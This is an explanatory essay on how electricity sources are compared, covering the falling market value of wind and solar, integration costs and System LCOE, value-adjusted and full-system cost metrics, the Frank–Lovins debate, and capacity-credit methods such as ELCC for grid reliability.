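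This decline affects how much wind a country should build. In *The Optimal Share of Variable Renewables*, Hirth (2013) estimated that if wind has a levelized cost of €50 per MWh, its best long-run share in north-western Europe is about 20 percent of consumption, though he warned that this figure was quite uncertain. If the wind were constant, the best share would be 60 percent. The levelized cost is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

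### What solar power is worth now

Recent American figures show a larger drop than anything in Hirth's German data. Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar*, estimated what the output of each large solar farm in the country was worth in 2024 and compared it with a "flat block", the same amount of power delivered evenly day and night:

| Grid | Solar share | Flat block, $/MWh | Solar, $/MWh | Value factor |
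|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 30% | 61 | 18 | 30% |
| Texas | 10% | 29 | 24 | 83% |
| Southwest Power Pool (central US) | 1% | 33 | 60 | 181% |

These numbers are not strictly comparable with Hirth's, because they include what a plant earns for being available at critical times as well as what it earns for energy. The income from availability explains why solar did so well in the central states. The three grids also differ for other reasons. In Texas, for example, congested power lines forced solar farms to waste 7 percent of their output. Even so, Seel and colleagues found the same pattern over time, with solar's value factor falling as its share grew.

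Joskow writes in his 2011 abstract that levelized cost "likely overvalues" wind compared with solar, because solar plants generate during the day, when prices are high. California has since built so much solar that this advantage has disappeared there. A solar farm in the state now looks more like the all-off-peak plant in his example than the all-peak one.

Spain seems to be moving the same way. Solar supplies 23 percent of its electricity, and developers added a record 10,105 MW in 2025. Acosta (2026), in *El 'boom' solar pierde fuelle*, reports that solar farms are earning lower prices, hours with zero or negative prices are becoming more common, and the profitability of new projects is in doubt.

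### Have falling costs kept ahead of falling value?

A source that loses value can still become a better investment if its costs fall faster than its value, as happened with solar in California between 2012 and 2019. Glenk and Reichelstein tracked this with a "levelized profit margin", which is the average market price, adjusted for the hours when a plant produces, minus the plant's levelized cost. By 2019 the margins of new wind and solar projects in California and Texas had risen to near zero or above.

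However, most of the wind, solar and gas plants that investors built in those years were not on track to make a profit. Glenk and Reichelstein suggest that investors had other reasons to build, such as California's legal requirement for renewable power. Gas plants in California had clearly negative margins throughout. They ran for fewer and fewer hours but earned more per hour as solar grew, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

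According to Seel and colleagues, the average levelized cost of a new American solar farm fell by 82 percent between 2010 and 2022, to $48 per MWh, and then rose to $60 by 2024. Financing and construction both became more expensive over those last two years. The average value of solar power dropped from $48 per MWh in 2023 to $32 in 2024.

In California, a new solar farm in 2024 had a levelized cost of $52 per MWh, or $34 after tax credits, and produced power worth $18 per MWh. Glenk and Reichelstein's conclusion no longer holds for new solar farms without batteries there. Nationally, power from solar farms that opened in 2022 was worth $5 per MWh more than it cost after tax credits, while power from those that opened in 2023 was worth $7 less.

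A single year is limited evidence. Cheap natural gas and a summer with fewer heat waves also lowered the value of solar in 2024, and the plants that opened in 2023 had only one full year of price data. Seel and colleagues assume new solar farms last 35 years, and gas may not stay cheap for that long. On the other hand, they assume investors require a return of only 3.26 percent above inflation. A higher rate would widen the gap between cost and value.

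The measure also omits a benefit to consumers. When solar farms push down the midday price, their owners lose revenue, but everyone who buys power at that price pays less. An $18 value gives an investor a reason not to build another solar farm without a battery at that cost, but the existing ones may still have been worth the money.

### Adding a battery

The obvious response is to store the midday power and sell it in the evening. In Joskow's example, moving all of the off-peak plant's output to peak hours would raise its revenue from $105,120 to $236,520, before counting the battery or the energy lost in it. (His draft calls this a fourfold increase, but the prices in the example give 2.25.)

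Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Barriers to Solar and Storage Hybrids*, modelled 280 American solar farms that have batteries. If the operators had known every price in advance, the batteries could have raised the average value of the farms' output in 2024 from $29 to $75 per MWh. In practice, the value at the 49 projects with usable records rose from $25 to $39, compared with $63 under perfect operation. Some operators charged at midday and discharged in the evening whatever the price, and some had to deliver at times set by contract.

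For new projects in 2024, a battery added about $25 per MWh to the levelized cost after tax credits, so a gain of $14 would not cover it. Results were better over the longer period of 2020–2024, when power from 25 projects with data on both costs and operations was worth an average of $8 per MWh more than it cost, after tax credits. In California, revenue roughly equalled cost. The sample is small and the period includes the high energy prices of 2022, but the results suggest that solar with a battery has come much closer to covering its costs in California than solar alone.

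Solar developers in California have largely stopped choosing the option with the lowest levelized cost. New American solar farms with batteries averaged $87 per MWh in 2024 before tax credits, and those without averaged $60. Yet 93 percent of the solar capacity waiting to connect to California's grid at the end of that year included a battery. Solar has kept growing as a result. According to EIA's *Solar generation in CAISO surpassed natural gas in the first five months*, solar farms on the state's main grid produced 21 percent more in January to May 2026 than in the same months of 2024, while gas plants produced 60 percent less.

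### When the comparison is still fair

When two plants run at the same times, the one with the lower levelized cost is also the more profitable, as Joskow noted. Hirth and colleagues give the example of a nuclear plant and a plant that burns lignite, a cheap form of coal. Both run most of the time because they cost little to run. Comparing their levelized costs is fair as long as they are also about equally far from their customers and equally slow to change their output.

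Whether two plants meet this test can change over time. Combined-cycle gas and nuclear plants met it when both ran through most of the year. Wind and solar have since replaced gas in many of the hours when Britain's gas plants used to run, so those plants now sell a different mix of hours from a reactor.

Even two solar farms with the same levelized cost can differ in worth, because electricity prices also vary by location. Seel and colleagues found that solar power was typically worth more in northern California than in the south. In New England, location made very little difference, and the value of solar power at farms near the top and bottom of the range differed by less than $2 per MWh. A buyer can therefore safely choose between two New England solar farms by levelized cost alone, but comparing two in California also requires checking local prices.

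## Integration costs and the attempts to repair the metric

If a megawatt-hour of wind power is worth €15 less than the average megawatt-hour that consumers buy, an analyst can treat the €15 as either a reduction in wind power's value or an addition to its cost. Hirth and colleagues observe that energy traders tend to prefer the first description, while grid operators and policymakers prefer the second. The second also suggests a way to repair levelized cost, because the €15 can be added to it directly when both are in euros per megawatt-hour.

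That €15 is wind's integration cost. Hirth and colleagues divide it into three parts, which come from the timing of a plant's output, errors in forecasting that output, and the plant's location.

### Timing, forecasts and location

Profile costs arise because a plant's output doesn't follow demand. From 4 to 14 November 2024, Germany had weak wind and heavy cloud. *Exceeding LCOE* (Juszczak 2024), a review for the Polish Economic Institute, reports that wind and solar supplied just under 15 percent of the country's electricity in those days, compared with 43 percent over the year. The demand left for other sources rose to 53 gigawatts, from an average of 32. To cover the difference, a country must either pay all year for plants that can meet it or buy electricity from a neighbour that has them. Germany did both, importing 12 percent of the electricity it needed. In about 30 studies that Hirth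 and colleagues reviewed, wind's profile costs are around €20 per MWh once wind supplies 30 to 40 percent of electricity.

Balancing costs come from forecast errors. A wind farm typically sells its output a day ahead. If the wind is weaker than expected, the grid operator has to find another plant to cover the shortfall at short notice. In Germany, the gap between day-ahead and last-minute prices has reached €1,400 per MWh in one direction and €1,600 in the other. Averaged over all wind output, though, the balancing cost is only about €2 to €4 per MWh.

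Grid costs come from the distance between generators and consumers. Hirth and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of Germany's wind turbines are in the north, two thirds of its consumption is in the south, and power is worth €6 per megawatt-hour more in the south. The average megawatt-hour consumed is then worth €4 more than the northern price, and the average megawatt-hour of wind only €2 more, so wind's location lowers its value by €2 per megawatt-hour. Most estimates of actual grid costs are below €15 per megawatt-hour.

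In the same example, timing reduces the value of wind power by €10 and forecast errors reduce it by €3, bringing the total reduction to €15. This sum is an approximation because the parts interact, and a policy that lowers one can raise another. Hirth and colleagues set the interaction to zero because nobody knows whether it is positive or negative.

Any of the three can also be negative, as profile costs often are for the first few wind farms on a grid.

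### System LCOE, step by step

Engineers used to estimate integration cost by adding up items such as reserves, backup plants and power lines, without showing that they had included every cost. *System LCOE* (Ueckerdt, Hirth and colleagues, 2013) instead compared the total cost of a power system with and without wind.

The obvious comparison doesn't work. When wind farms join a grid, the other plants burn less fuel, so their total cost falls, and the saving hides whatever extra cost the wind has caused. Ueckerdt and colleagues therefore looked at the other plants' cost *per megawatt-hour*. If wind caused no trouble, the other plants' cost would fall in proportion to their output. Integration cost is the amount by which it falls short of that:

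$$C_{\text{int}} = C_{\text{rest}} - \frac{E_{\text{rest}}}{E_{\text{load}}}\,C_0$$

Here *C*<sub>rest</sub> is the cost of everything except the wind farms, *E*<sub>rest</sub> is the demand that wind leaves for other plants, *E*<sub>load</sub> is total demand, and *C*<sub>0</sub> is what the whole system would cost without wind.

Take an imaginary grid with a demand of 100 MWh, which costs $7,000 to meet without wind, or $70 per MWh:

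| Wind, MWh | Other plants, MWh | Cost of other plants | Cost if proportional | Integration cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $7,000 | $7,000 | $0 |
| 30 | 70 | $5,300 | $4,900 | $400 |
| 40 | 60 | $4,900 | $4,200 | $700 |

With 40 MWh of wind, the average integration cost is $700 / 40, or $17.50 per MWh. But the last ten MWh added $300, or $30 per MWh. System LCOE adds this marginal figure to the levelized cost of wind.

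If wind has a levelized cost of $50 per MWh, adding the average integration cost brings it to $67.50, below the $70 of the grid without wind, but adding the marginal integration cost brings it to $80. The marginal figure is the right one for deciding whether to add the last ten MWh of wind. Those ten MWh cost $500 to generate and saved the other plants only $400, so going from 30 to 40 MWh of wind raised the total bill from $6,800 to $6,900.

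The general result follows from differentiating the formula with respect to wind output. Each extra megawatt-hour of wind reduces *E*<sub>rest</sub> by one, so

$$\text{System LCOE} = C'_{\text{wind}} + C'_{\text{rest}} + \frac{C_0}{E_{\text{load}}}$$

When total cost is at its lowest, one more megawatt-hour of wind costs as much as it saves elsewhere, so the first two terms cancel, leaving the average cost of the system without wind. The best amount of wind is therefore the amount at which its System LCOE rises to that average.

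Comparing wind's levelized cost with its market value should give the same answer. In the imaginary grid, the last ten MWh saved $40 each, $30 less than the $70 average, and that $30 is the marginal integration cost. The equivalence assumes perfect markets, in which prices reflect all costs.

### What happens as wind grows

Ueckerdt and colleagues applied the definition to a model of a grid like Germany's, using German demand and wind output data from 2011. They assumed a levelized cost of €60 per MWh for wind and a carbon price of €20 a ton. They used the model to find the cheapest mix of gas, coal and nuclear plants to meet the demand that wind didn't cover. They calculated only profile costs this way and took the figures for balancing and grid costs from earlier studies.

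Wind's integration cost was slightly negative at first but rose steeply as its share of electricity grew. At a 40 percent share, it reached €60 per MWh, as much as the cost of generating the power. The next megawatt-hour of wind therefore cost €120, half of it incurred outside the wind farm.

Profile costs were the largest integration cost. At a wind share of 30 percent, they were already about €30 per MWh, while the marginal balancing cost was about €5. Marginal grid costs reached about €13 at the highest shares. Ueckerdt and colleagues further divided profile costs into components.

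At moderate shares of wind and solar, the largest part of integration costs comes from conventional plants standing idle more often. Ueckerdt and Hirth (2021), in *System Integration Costs*, estimate that fuel-burning plants run at an average of about 70 percent of capacity in a grid with little wind and solar, and about 45 percent where they supply 40 percent of the power. A combined-cycle gas plant with fixed costs of €100,000 per megawatt a year has to recover €16 of those costs per megawatt-hour in the first grid and €25 in the second.

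Surplus power becomes the bigger problem once wind reaches a share of about 25 percent, or solar about 15 percent. If a fifth of a new turbine's output arrives when nobody can use it, the useful remainder costs a quarter more, or €75 per MWh instead of €60. This is why the curve bends upward at high shares. A third part, backup, was small and roughly constant. Its cost arises because owners can't retire as many old plants as they could if the new source were reliable. The word "backup" is a little misleading, because a wind farm that joins a grid with enough plants doesn't require new ones.

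These are long-run results. The effect was considerably larger when the model kept the old mix of plants, as was the fall in wind's market value. Over time, owners build fewer nuclear and coal plants and more gas turbines, and when wind's share is low they can let some plants close without replacing them.

That was the only adjustment the model allowed, so Ueckerdt and colleagues call their profile costs an upper limit. Power lines to neighbouring countries would lower them, provided the neighbours haven't built the same kind of wind and solar farms. Storage would too, but it has to hold power for weeks or seasons to make a large difference. Turning electricity into hydrogen, then methane and then back into electricity can do this, but more than half of the energy is lost. If consumers could cheaply move their demand to any time of year, profile costs would disappear, though Ueckerdt and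 colleagues don't consider that realistic.

The wider literature gives lower figures than the 2013 model. Hirth and colleagues put total integration costs for wind at €25 to €35 per MWh at a share of 30 to 40 percent, and LSE's *Beyond the levelised cost of electricity* says integration costs can reach $25 to $30 at high renewable shares. A more typical estimate is therefore about half of wind's generation cost, rather than all of it. Integration costs are probably small enough to ignore up to a wind share of about 10 percent.

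### Avoided cost and value-adjusted cost

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) leaves levelized cost unchanged and publishes a second number, "levelized avoided cost", next to it. EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) defines this as the revenue available to a plant over the period its levelized cost covers. Dividing it by levelized cost gives a value-cost ratio, and a plant with a ratio above one should pay for itself. In Joskow's example, the ratio is 1.02 for the dispatchable plant and 0.70 for the variable plant that produces only off-peak, although their levelized costs are a dollar apart.

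EIA gets the avoided cost from a model of the American energy system, so the ratio depends on the model's projection of what other companies will build. EIA calls the ratio a reasonable first comparison of competitiveness across technologies, but says it doesn't capture everything that determines which plants the model adds. Sukunta noted that in EIA's 2020 outlook, the avoided and levelized costs of wind and solar would both decline over time, but the levelized costs would decline much faster.

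The International Energy Agency, by contrast, combines cost and value in one figure. Its value-adjusted LCOE, introduced in 2018, starts from levelized cost and makes three corrections. An hourly model estimates what each technology's energy is worth, what it contributes at times of scarcity and how much flexibility it offers. If a technology is below the system average on any of these, the difference goes on its cost, and if it is above average, the difference comes off. Juszczak reproduces the agency's projections for 2050, in dollars per MWh:

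| Source | US, levelized | US, value-adjusted | China, levelized | China, value-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 25 | 60 | 25 | 70 |
| Onshore wind | 30 | 40 | 35 | 50 |
| Nuclear | 100 | 100 | 65 | 65 |
| Gas | 120 | 75 | 140 | 90 |

Before the adjustment, Chinese solar costs less than half as much as nuclear power, but afterward it costs slightly more than nuclear. In the United States, wind replaces solar as the cheapest source, though solar remains cheaper than gas. The agency acknowledges that the figures leave out environmental damage and part of the cost of connecting plants to the grid.

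Adding a battery to the solar farm also makes a large difference. Schoenfisch (2025) uses the same metric in *The evolving role of thermal and clean firm technologies*, a presentation for the agency, and finds that solar with batteries can be among the most competitive sources in many markets.

### Making one source do everything

Idel, in *Levelized Full System Costs of Electricity*, took a more drastic approach. His metric is the cost of supplying a whole market from a single source plus storage. System LCOE changes with the share of wind, whereas Idel's method gives one number per technology and market, as ordinary levelized cost does. The forum contributor DB2, in *Levelized full system costs of electric*, copies out his 2022 results, in dollars per MWh:

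| Source, with storage | Germany | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1,548 | 413 |
| Wind | 504 | 291 |
| Wind and solar together | 454 | 225 |
| Nuclear | 106 | 122 |
| Combined-cycle gas | 35 | 40 |

The solar figures are so high because the system has to be sized for the worst stretch of the year. German demand peaks on winter evenings, when solar panels produce nothing, so an all-solar Germany would need enough panels for December and enough storage for the nights and dark weeks, even though most of that equipment would be little used in July.

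Energy Bad Boys, a newsletter critical of renewables, modelled a similar case in *The "Baseload" Solar Beatdown*. Supplying a constant 1,000 MW in Texas from solar and batteries alone took 16,000 MW of panels and 57,600 MWh of batteries, and cost $600 per MWh. At a capacity factor of 25 percent, 4,000 MW of panels would produce that much electricity over a year. The other 12,000 MW cover bad weather and battery losses. The cost fell quickly once the model could use some gas.

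Idel's second version requires each source to meet only 95 percent of demand. On this basis, Juszczak puts the cost of wind and solar together at up to $224, about half the $454 in the first version, though newer cost data may explain part of the drop. The mix is still more expensive than nuclear power.

Another metric in Juszczak's review depends heavily on which technologies are allowed to support wind and solar. Researchers in Erlangen and Nuremberg calculated the cheapest way to cover a fixed pattern of demand with wind, solar and different kinds of support. The levelized costs were €41 per MWh for wind and €21 for solar. Covering demand cost €211 per MWh with batteries as the only support, €80 with batteries and gas, and €71 with batteries, gas and hydrogen. Removing gas but keeping hydrogen added five cents. "Full cost" figures of €211 and €71 may therefore describe the same wind farms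 and solar panels, and differ because of the support the calculation allows.

Idel's numbers are a useful warning against assuming that cheap solar panels make a cheap all-solar grid. They are a poor guide to the more common decision of whether a country with gas, hydro and wind should build its next solar farm.

### Whose cost is it?

All these repairs assign costs to individual sources, and there is often no unique way to do that. For example, demand on a windy night might be 1,000 MW, with nuclear reactors running that cannot go below 700 MW and wind farms able to produce 500 MW. The wind farms would have to waste the extra 200 MW.

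The with-and-without test measures how much waste each source causes by comparing the system with and without that source. If either the wind farms or the reactors were removed, the other source and a gas plant would meet demand with no waste. The test therefore attributes all 200 MW of waste to the wind farms and all 200 MW to the reactors, for a total of twice the actual loss.

Analysts usually assign integration costs to the wind farms because they were built after the reactors. If the country had built the wind farms first, the same reasoning would assign the costs to the reactors. Ueckerdt and colleagues note that their definition of integration costs works for any technology, using a system without that technology as the baseline. They applied it to wind and solar because they expected those technologies to have much larger integration costs.

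Hirth and colleagues even doubt whether it makes sense to distinguish variable from dispatchable plants. Nuclear reactors produce at night as well as in the evening, so their power is also worth less than the average that consumers pay, and their inflexibility lowers its value further. Hirth and colleagues consider wind and solar at high shares unusual only for the size of their integration costs.

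The estimate also depends on the hypothetical plant that replaces wind in the comparison. Many studies used a plant with constant output, which saves different fuel at different hours than wind does. Their results therefore mix the cost of wind's forecast errors with the effect of this difference in timing. Ueckerdt and colleagues count that difference as part of integration cost, while earlier studies tried to remove it. They concluded that no single comparison plant would suit every model.

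In 2021, Ueckerdt and Hirth listed nine published definitions of integration cost, some covering only running costs and others including investment. They still offered System LCOE, but for people who "insist" on a single metric. They also warned against inferring integration cost directly from market prices, because German wholesale prices don't reflect network bottlenecks, no market fully prices climate damage, and power markets can take years to adjust to new plants.

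Their example from India shows how much solar's share depends on factors other than the cost of the panels. A 2019 analysis at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated what share of India's electricity solar should supply in 2040, using the same range of panel costs throughout. The share was initially between 0 and 20 percent, whether the coal fleet was fixed as planned or left for the model to determine. Adding the expected demand from air conditioners raised it to between 10 and 23 percent. A carbon price of $50 a ton raised it to 30 to 40 percent, and batteries at their 2020 cost raised it to 40 to 50 percent. With batteries at half that cost, it was over 50 percent.

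### Frank and Lovins

A better metric can still give a bad answer if the inputs are wrong. In May 2014 the economist Charles Frank published a paper at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that compared five ways of replacing coal power. Frank (2014) estimated each technology's net benefit rather than relying on levelized cost. He counted the fuel and plants each would save and the carbon emissions it would avoid, valued at $50 a ton. Gas came first, followed by nuclear, hydro, wind and solar. *The Economist* gave the paper a full page.

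Amory Lovins, chief scientist of the Rocky Mountain Institute, which promotes renewables and energy efficiency, agreed that value should count, but his summary was "good question, wrong answer". *An initial critique of Dr. Charles R. Frank, Jr.'s working paper* (Lovins, 2014) compares Frank's capacity factors with official data for 2008 to 2013. Frank assumed 25.5 percent for wind (the data showed 31 percent), 15.5 percent for solar (20.4 percent) and 92 percent for combined-cycle gas (44 percent).

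In *Alternative Energies Debate—Sorry, Wrong Numbers*, Lovins kept Frank's method but replaced nine of its inputs. Hydro then ranked first, followed by gas, wind, solar and nuclear. This ranking was also sensitive to the inputs. According to a footnote in the longer critique, solar still came last at average 2012 construction costs and overtook gas and nuclear only at about $2,000 per kilowatt.

In *Alternative Energies Debate—The Net Benefits of Low and No-Carbon Electricity Technologies*, Frank accepted the newer capacity factors for wind and solar. Wind then had a net benefit of $32,591 per megawatt per year and solar a loss of $161,941, but the ranking did not change. In *Alternative Energies Debate—More Data Improvement, Same Results*, he then accepted Lovins's higher running costs for nuclear plants. This cut nuclear's net benefit from $261,262 to $80,138 and moved it from second place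 to third.

Lovins also made mistakes. He wrote that assuming a wind farm lasts 20 years instead of 25 raised its yearly capital charge by a quarter. Frank put the increase at 9 percent in *Alternative Energies Debate—All Things Considered*, and the mortgage formula gives the same figure at Lazard's discount rate.

Lovins and Frank never settled the capacity factor for gas. Lovins used the average for existing plants. Frank replied that a new, efficient plant would run more than old ones, especially with a carbon price that displaced coal. In the discussion that DB2 started, quoted EIA figures put the capacity factor of the newest American combined-cycle plants at 66 percent in 2022, and of those from 1999 to 2013 at 57 percent. New plants do run more, but not nearly as much as Frank assumed, at least without his carbon price. As in the British comparison of wind with new gas plants, fixing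 this figure in advance partly determines the result.

Frank and Lovins hardly disagreed about the integration costs that critics of wind power often stress. Frank allowed $2.70 per MWh for balancing and for starting and stopping other plants, and said there was no real dispute about it. Lovins thought integration costs were generally small for wind and solar and probably larger for big conventional plants, whose costs grids traditionally spread over all customers. He concluded that counting integration costs would not change the ranking by levelized cost. That conclusion was more plausible when wind and solar supplied little of America's power than it is now in California, where solar output is worth less than a third as much as constant output.

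Frank's inputs are at least as outdated. He estimated that power from a new solar plant cost at least three times as much as power from coal and gas. Dardour and Zamora (2026), writing for the International Renewable Energy Agency, put the average levelized cost of new plants worldwide in 2025 at $44 per MWh for solar and $33 for onshore wind. More than 90 percent of new large renewable projects that year had lower costs than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant. The old ranking is no longer useful, although we can't work out what Frank's net benefits would be today from levelized costs alone.

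### Comparing whole systems

Since 2025, several organisations have again called for grid-level comparisons. Clean Air Task Force's *Beyond LCOE* (2025) argues that levelized cost is especially unsuitable for planning deep cuts in emissions. It recommends value-adjusted and avoided-cost metrics, along with models of complete power systems.

A 2025 expert report for the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe also calls on governments to use full system costs, according to LSE. The commission held an invitation-only workshop on the approach in London that December. *The True Cost of Resilient and Carbon-Neutral Electricity Systems* (2025), a notice from the International Gas Union, lists the World Nuclear Association among the contributors. Gas and nuclear companies benefit when a metric adds integration costs to wind and solar. That is a good reason to check which forms of storage and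 flexibility the estimates allow, though it doesn't make the estimates wrong.

CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Ontario approved a small nuclear reactor at Darlington on this basis, even though its levelized cost is higher than that of wind or solar. The grid operator had found that the reactor would be cheaper overall than meeting the same reliability requirements with renewables, batteries and new power lines. Because it compared two complete ways of meeting the same need, the operator didn't have to decide how much of the shared cost belonged to each plant. The operator of another grid would have to repeat the calculation with its own weather, demand and existing plants.

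## How grid planners credit a plant for reliability when plants interact

To hold different sets of plants to the same reliability requirement, as Ontario's grid operator did, planners need to know how much each plant helps prevent shortages, which is different from how much electricity it produces.

For decades, grid planners hardly had to measure how much each plant contributed to reliability. *Resource Adequacy for the Energy Transition* (Ming, Schlag and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the consultancy E3, describes the old method. A utility forecast the highest demand of a typical year, added a margin of 15 to 20 percent, and built plants until their rated capacities added up to that total. The method assumed that shortages come when demand peaks, that all plants perform about equally well at those times, and that no plant changes what another contributes. These assumptions were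 never strictly true, but they were close enough when nearly every plant could run at full power on request.

### Measuring a plant against a perfect one

The capacity credit has replaced this simple addition. It is the amount of perfectly reliable capacity that a source could replace, as a share of its rated size. American planners call it ELCC, for effective load carrying capability, and calculate it by simulation:

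1. Run a model of the grid through many simulated years of hourly demand, weather and plant breakdowns, and count the days with a shortage.
2. Adjust demand until shortages occur at the target rate, commonly one day in ten years, or 0.1 days a year.
3. Add the source and run the model again. Shortages become rarer.
4. Raise demand by the same amount in every hour until shortages are back at 0.1 days a year.

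If a 1,000 MW wind farm lets the grid carry 370 MW more demand, its capacity credit is 37 percent, because a 370 MW plant that never failed could meet the same extra demand. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. Its *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* describes one step of the calculation, in which PJM changes the year's peak demand repeatedly until the model reaches the reliability target.

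Capacity credit differs from capacity factor. A gas peaking plant may run for only a tenth of the year and still earn a high credit, because it is usually available when the grid is at risk of a shortage. A solar farm in PJM produces 18 percent of its maximum output over a year, but its credit is lower than that because many of the hours with a risk of shortage are dark.

### Saturation and diversity

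In August 2020, California's grid operator had to cut power to customers in rotation. The blackouts came after sunset, when demand was well below its afternoon peak but solar output had fallen to almost nothing. Near-misses followed in September 2022 and September 2024. More solar panels would have done little to prevent any of these events, because existing panels had already removed the daytime risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *ELCC Explained* calls the first solar plant on a grid a "reliability rockstar", but each later plant has fewer daytime shortages left to prevent, an effect planners call saturation.

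*Average and Marginal Capacity Credit Values of Renewable Energy and Battery Storage* (Pham, Cole and Gagnon, 2024) projects how far capacity credits might fall in 53 scenarios for the American grid. For solar farms already built, the median credit falls from 21 percent in 2026 to 3.5 percent in 2050. The credit for the next solar farm drops to around 2 percent by 2030 and in most cases reaches zero after 2042. The next onshore wind farm keeps a median credit of 11 or 12 percent throughout, because wind output isn't confined to the same few hours each day.

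Pham and colleagues took a shortcut to get these figures. They used weather from 2007 to 2013 and looked at the ten hours with the highest demand left over after wind and solar, rather than simulating breakdowns. They note that those hours may not include the worst moments for a grid, such as when a storm also disables power plants.

The credit for additional batteries eventually falls too, because batteries run out of charge. Pham and colleagues give the example of a grid that adds three batteries, each able to deliver 100 MW for two hours. The highest part of the evening peak lasts only an hour, so the first battery cuts the peak by 100 MW and has half its charge left. That leftover charge helps the second battery cut the peak by another 100 MW. The remaining peak is then so long that cutting it by a further 100 MW would take a five-hour battery. The third battery can cover only two of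 those five hours, so its credit is 40 percent. The total credit for the three batteries is 240 MW, an average of 80 percent.

Two different sources can also raise each other's reliability value. Arne Olson of E3 (2026), in *Application of the Critical Periods Reliability Framework in Long-term Capacity Expansion Modeling*, gives an example in which 5,000 MW of solar alone adds about 100 MW of perfect capacity to a grid, and 5,000 MW of batteries alone adds about 2,000 MW. Together they add about 3,000 MW, which is 900 MW more than the sum of their separate contributions. Solar shortens the period when shortages are likely to a few hours after sunset, and batteries can last that long.

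This "diversity benefit" depends on the sources having different weaknesses. Ming and colleagues point out that batteries, hydro plants with small reservoirs, and customers who agree to cut their use once a day all do much the same job. They all flatten the same evening peak, so each lowers the credit of the others.

### Dividing a shared credit

Solar's share of the 3,000 MW depends on whether it is counted before or after the batteries. A source's first-in credit is what it adds when none of the others is there yet, and its last-in credit is what it adds when all the others are already in place. In Olson's example, solar's first-in credit is 100 MW. Its last-in credit is 1,000 MW, because adding it after the batteries raises the total from 2,000 to 3,000 MW. The batteries' last-in credit is 2,900 MW, which is the 3,000 MW total minus the 100 MW that solar provides alone.

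| Method | Solar, MW | Batteries, MW | Sum, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-in | 100 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| Last-in | 1,000 | 2,900 | 3,900 |
| Delta | 550 | 2,450 | 3,000 |

The first-in credits leave out the diversity benefit and the last-in credits count it twice. The delta method starts from the last-in credits and corrects them until they add up:

$$\text{credit}_j = L_j + (F_j - L_j)\,\frac{P - \sum L}{\sum (F - L)}$$

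Here *F* and *L* are a source's first-in and last-in credits, and *P* is the credit of the whole set. The sources whose two credits differ most interact most with the rest, so they receive most of the correction. In the example, solar and the batteries have equal differences, so they share the 900 MW evenly.

The delta credits add up correctly, but the even split is still a convention. An article in Utility Dive called the allocation a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because solar and batteries each help the other serve evening demand. Stenclik (2023), in *Ensuring Efficient Reliability*, a report for an industry task force, says that modellers often separate such effects arbitrarily. Olson says there is no unique way to divide them.

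For a decision about what to build next, nobody needs to divide anything. Olson treats the credit of the whole fleet as a surface whose height depends on the amount of each source:

$$\text{fleet credit} = f(G_1, G_2, \ldots, G_n) \qquad \text{marginal credit of source } i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial G_i}$$

The marginal credit measures how much one more megawatt of a source would add to reliability, which is the slope of the surface at the grid's current mix of sources. It resembles a last-in credit, but for a single megawatt instead of a whole plant or class. An average credit is the total contribution of a class divided by its capacity.

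### Why operators disagree

The choice between marginal and average credit is disputed because it affects how much plant owners earn. Many American operators hold auctions in which they pay owners to keep their plants available, and the credit determines how many megawatts each owner can sell. In PJM's auction for 2027/28, customers who offer to cut their demand sold 7,299 MW, up from 5,531 MW. According to the American Public Power Association, they had offered about as much as before, and the increase came from a higher rating.

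If the operator pays each of the three batteries for the average of 80 MW, the third owner is paid for twice what that battery added, and investors have a reason to build a fourth that would add even less. If it pays each for the marginal 40 MW, it pays for 120 MW and gets 240 MW, and the first two owners can fairly complain that without their batteries the grid would lose more capacity than they are paid for. Pham and colleagues report that operators make both arguments. Those who favour marginal credit want accurate price signals that steer investors towards longer-lasting batteries and a better balance of wind and solar, while those who favour average credit want to reward plants for their total contribution.

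Grid operators have mostly been moving toward marginal credit. By Olson's account, the federal regulator approved it for New York's operator, NYISO, in late 2022 and for PJM in 2024. It also approved a related method in 2024 for MISO, which runs much of the Midwest's grid. New England's operator is proposing a similar change.

Marginal credits usually add up to less than the fleet is worth, so an operator that relied on them without adjusting its purchase target would buy too much capacity. Ming and colleagues therefore distinguish the capacity a grid needs from the amount an operator should buy after accounting for interactions between plants. If the three batteries can sell only 120 MW, which is 120 MW less than they contribute together, the operator can lower its purchase target by that shortfall. Customers then get the additional 120 MW without paying for it, much as a miller pays every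 farmer the price of the last ton of wheat even if some of the wheat was worth more to him.

Operators' ratings aren't comparable unless all operators use the same method. Lazard lists storage at 95 percent in MISO and 55 percent in PJM. MISO gives every storage project 95 percent until it has at least 30 projects to calculate a real average from, so the gap reflects differences in the operators' rules more than differences in the batteries.

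### Two proposals from 2026

Cantor, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced Capacity Accreditation of Future Energy System Resources with Deep Uncertainties*, argue for the delta method, with additions for congested power lines and a changing climate. They tested it on a standard model grid with demand and weather from New Jersey. In December, six wind and solar farms were together worth 1,091 MW, but their last-in credits summed to about 524 MW. In April, three solar farms and three batteries were together worth about 1,250 MW, but their last-in credits summed to roughly 2,270 MW. An operator that added up last-in credits would buy too much capacity in the first case and too little in the second.

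Location also mattered. In June, hot and congested lines kept the batteries from storing surplus solar power, and adding the batteries lowered the solar farms' combined credit by 130 MW.

The errors from last-in credit may be smaller in practice than in the test. Some of the farms tested were as large as 2,000 MW, and removing one changes the grid far more than removing a single megawatt would. Cantor and colleagues also gave every month the same reliability target. Real grids are seldom short of power in April, so the April error probably matters less than its size suggests.

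In *Reformulating Energy Storage Capacity Accreditation Problem with Marginal Reliability Impact*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep marginal credit and try to make it easier to calculate. Their measure is the reduction in expected unserved energy (the demand a grid fails to meet) from one more megawatt of a source, divided by the reduction from one more megawatt of a perfect plant. Operators usually estimate this by rerunning the whole simulation with a little more of the source. This takes a lot of computing, and the result can depend on how much they add.

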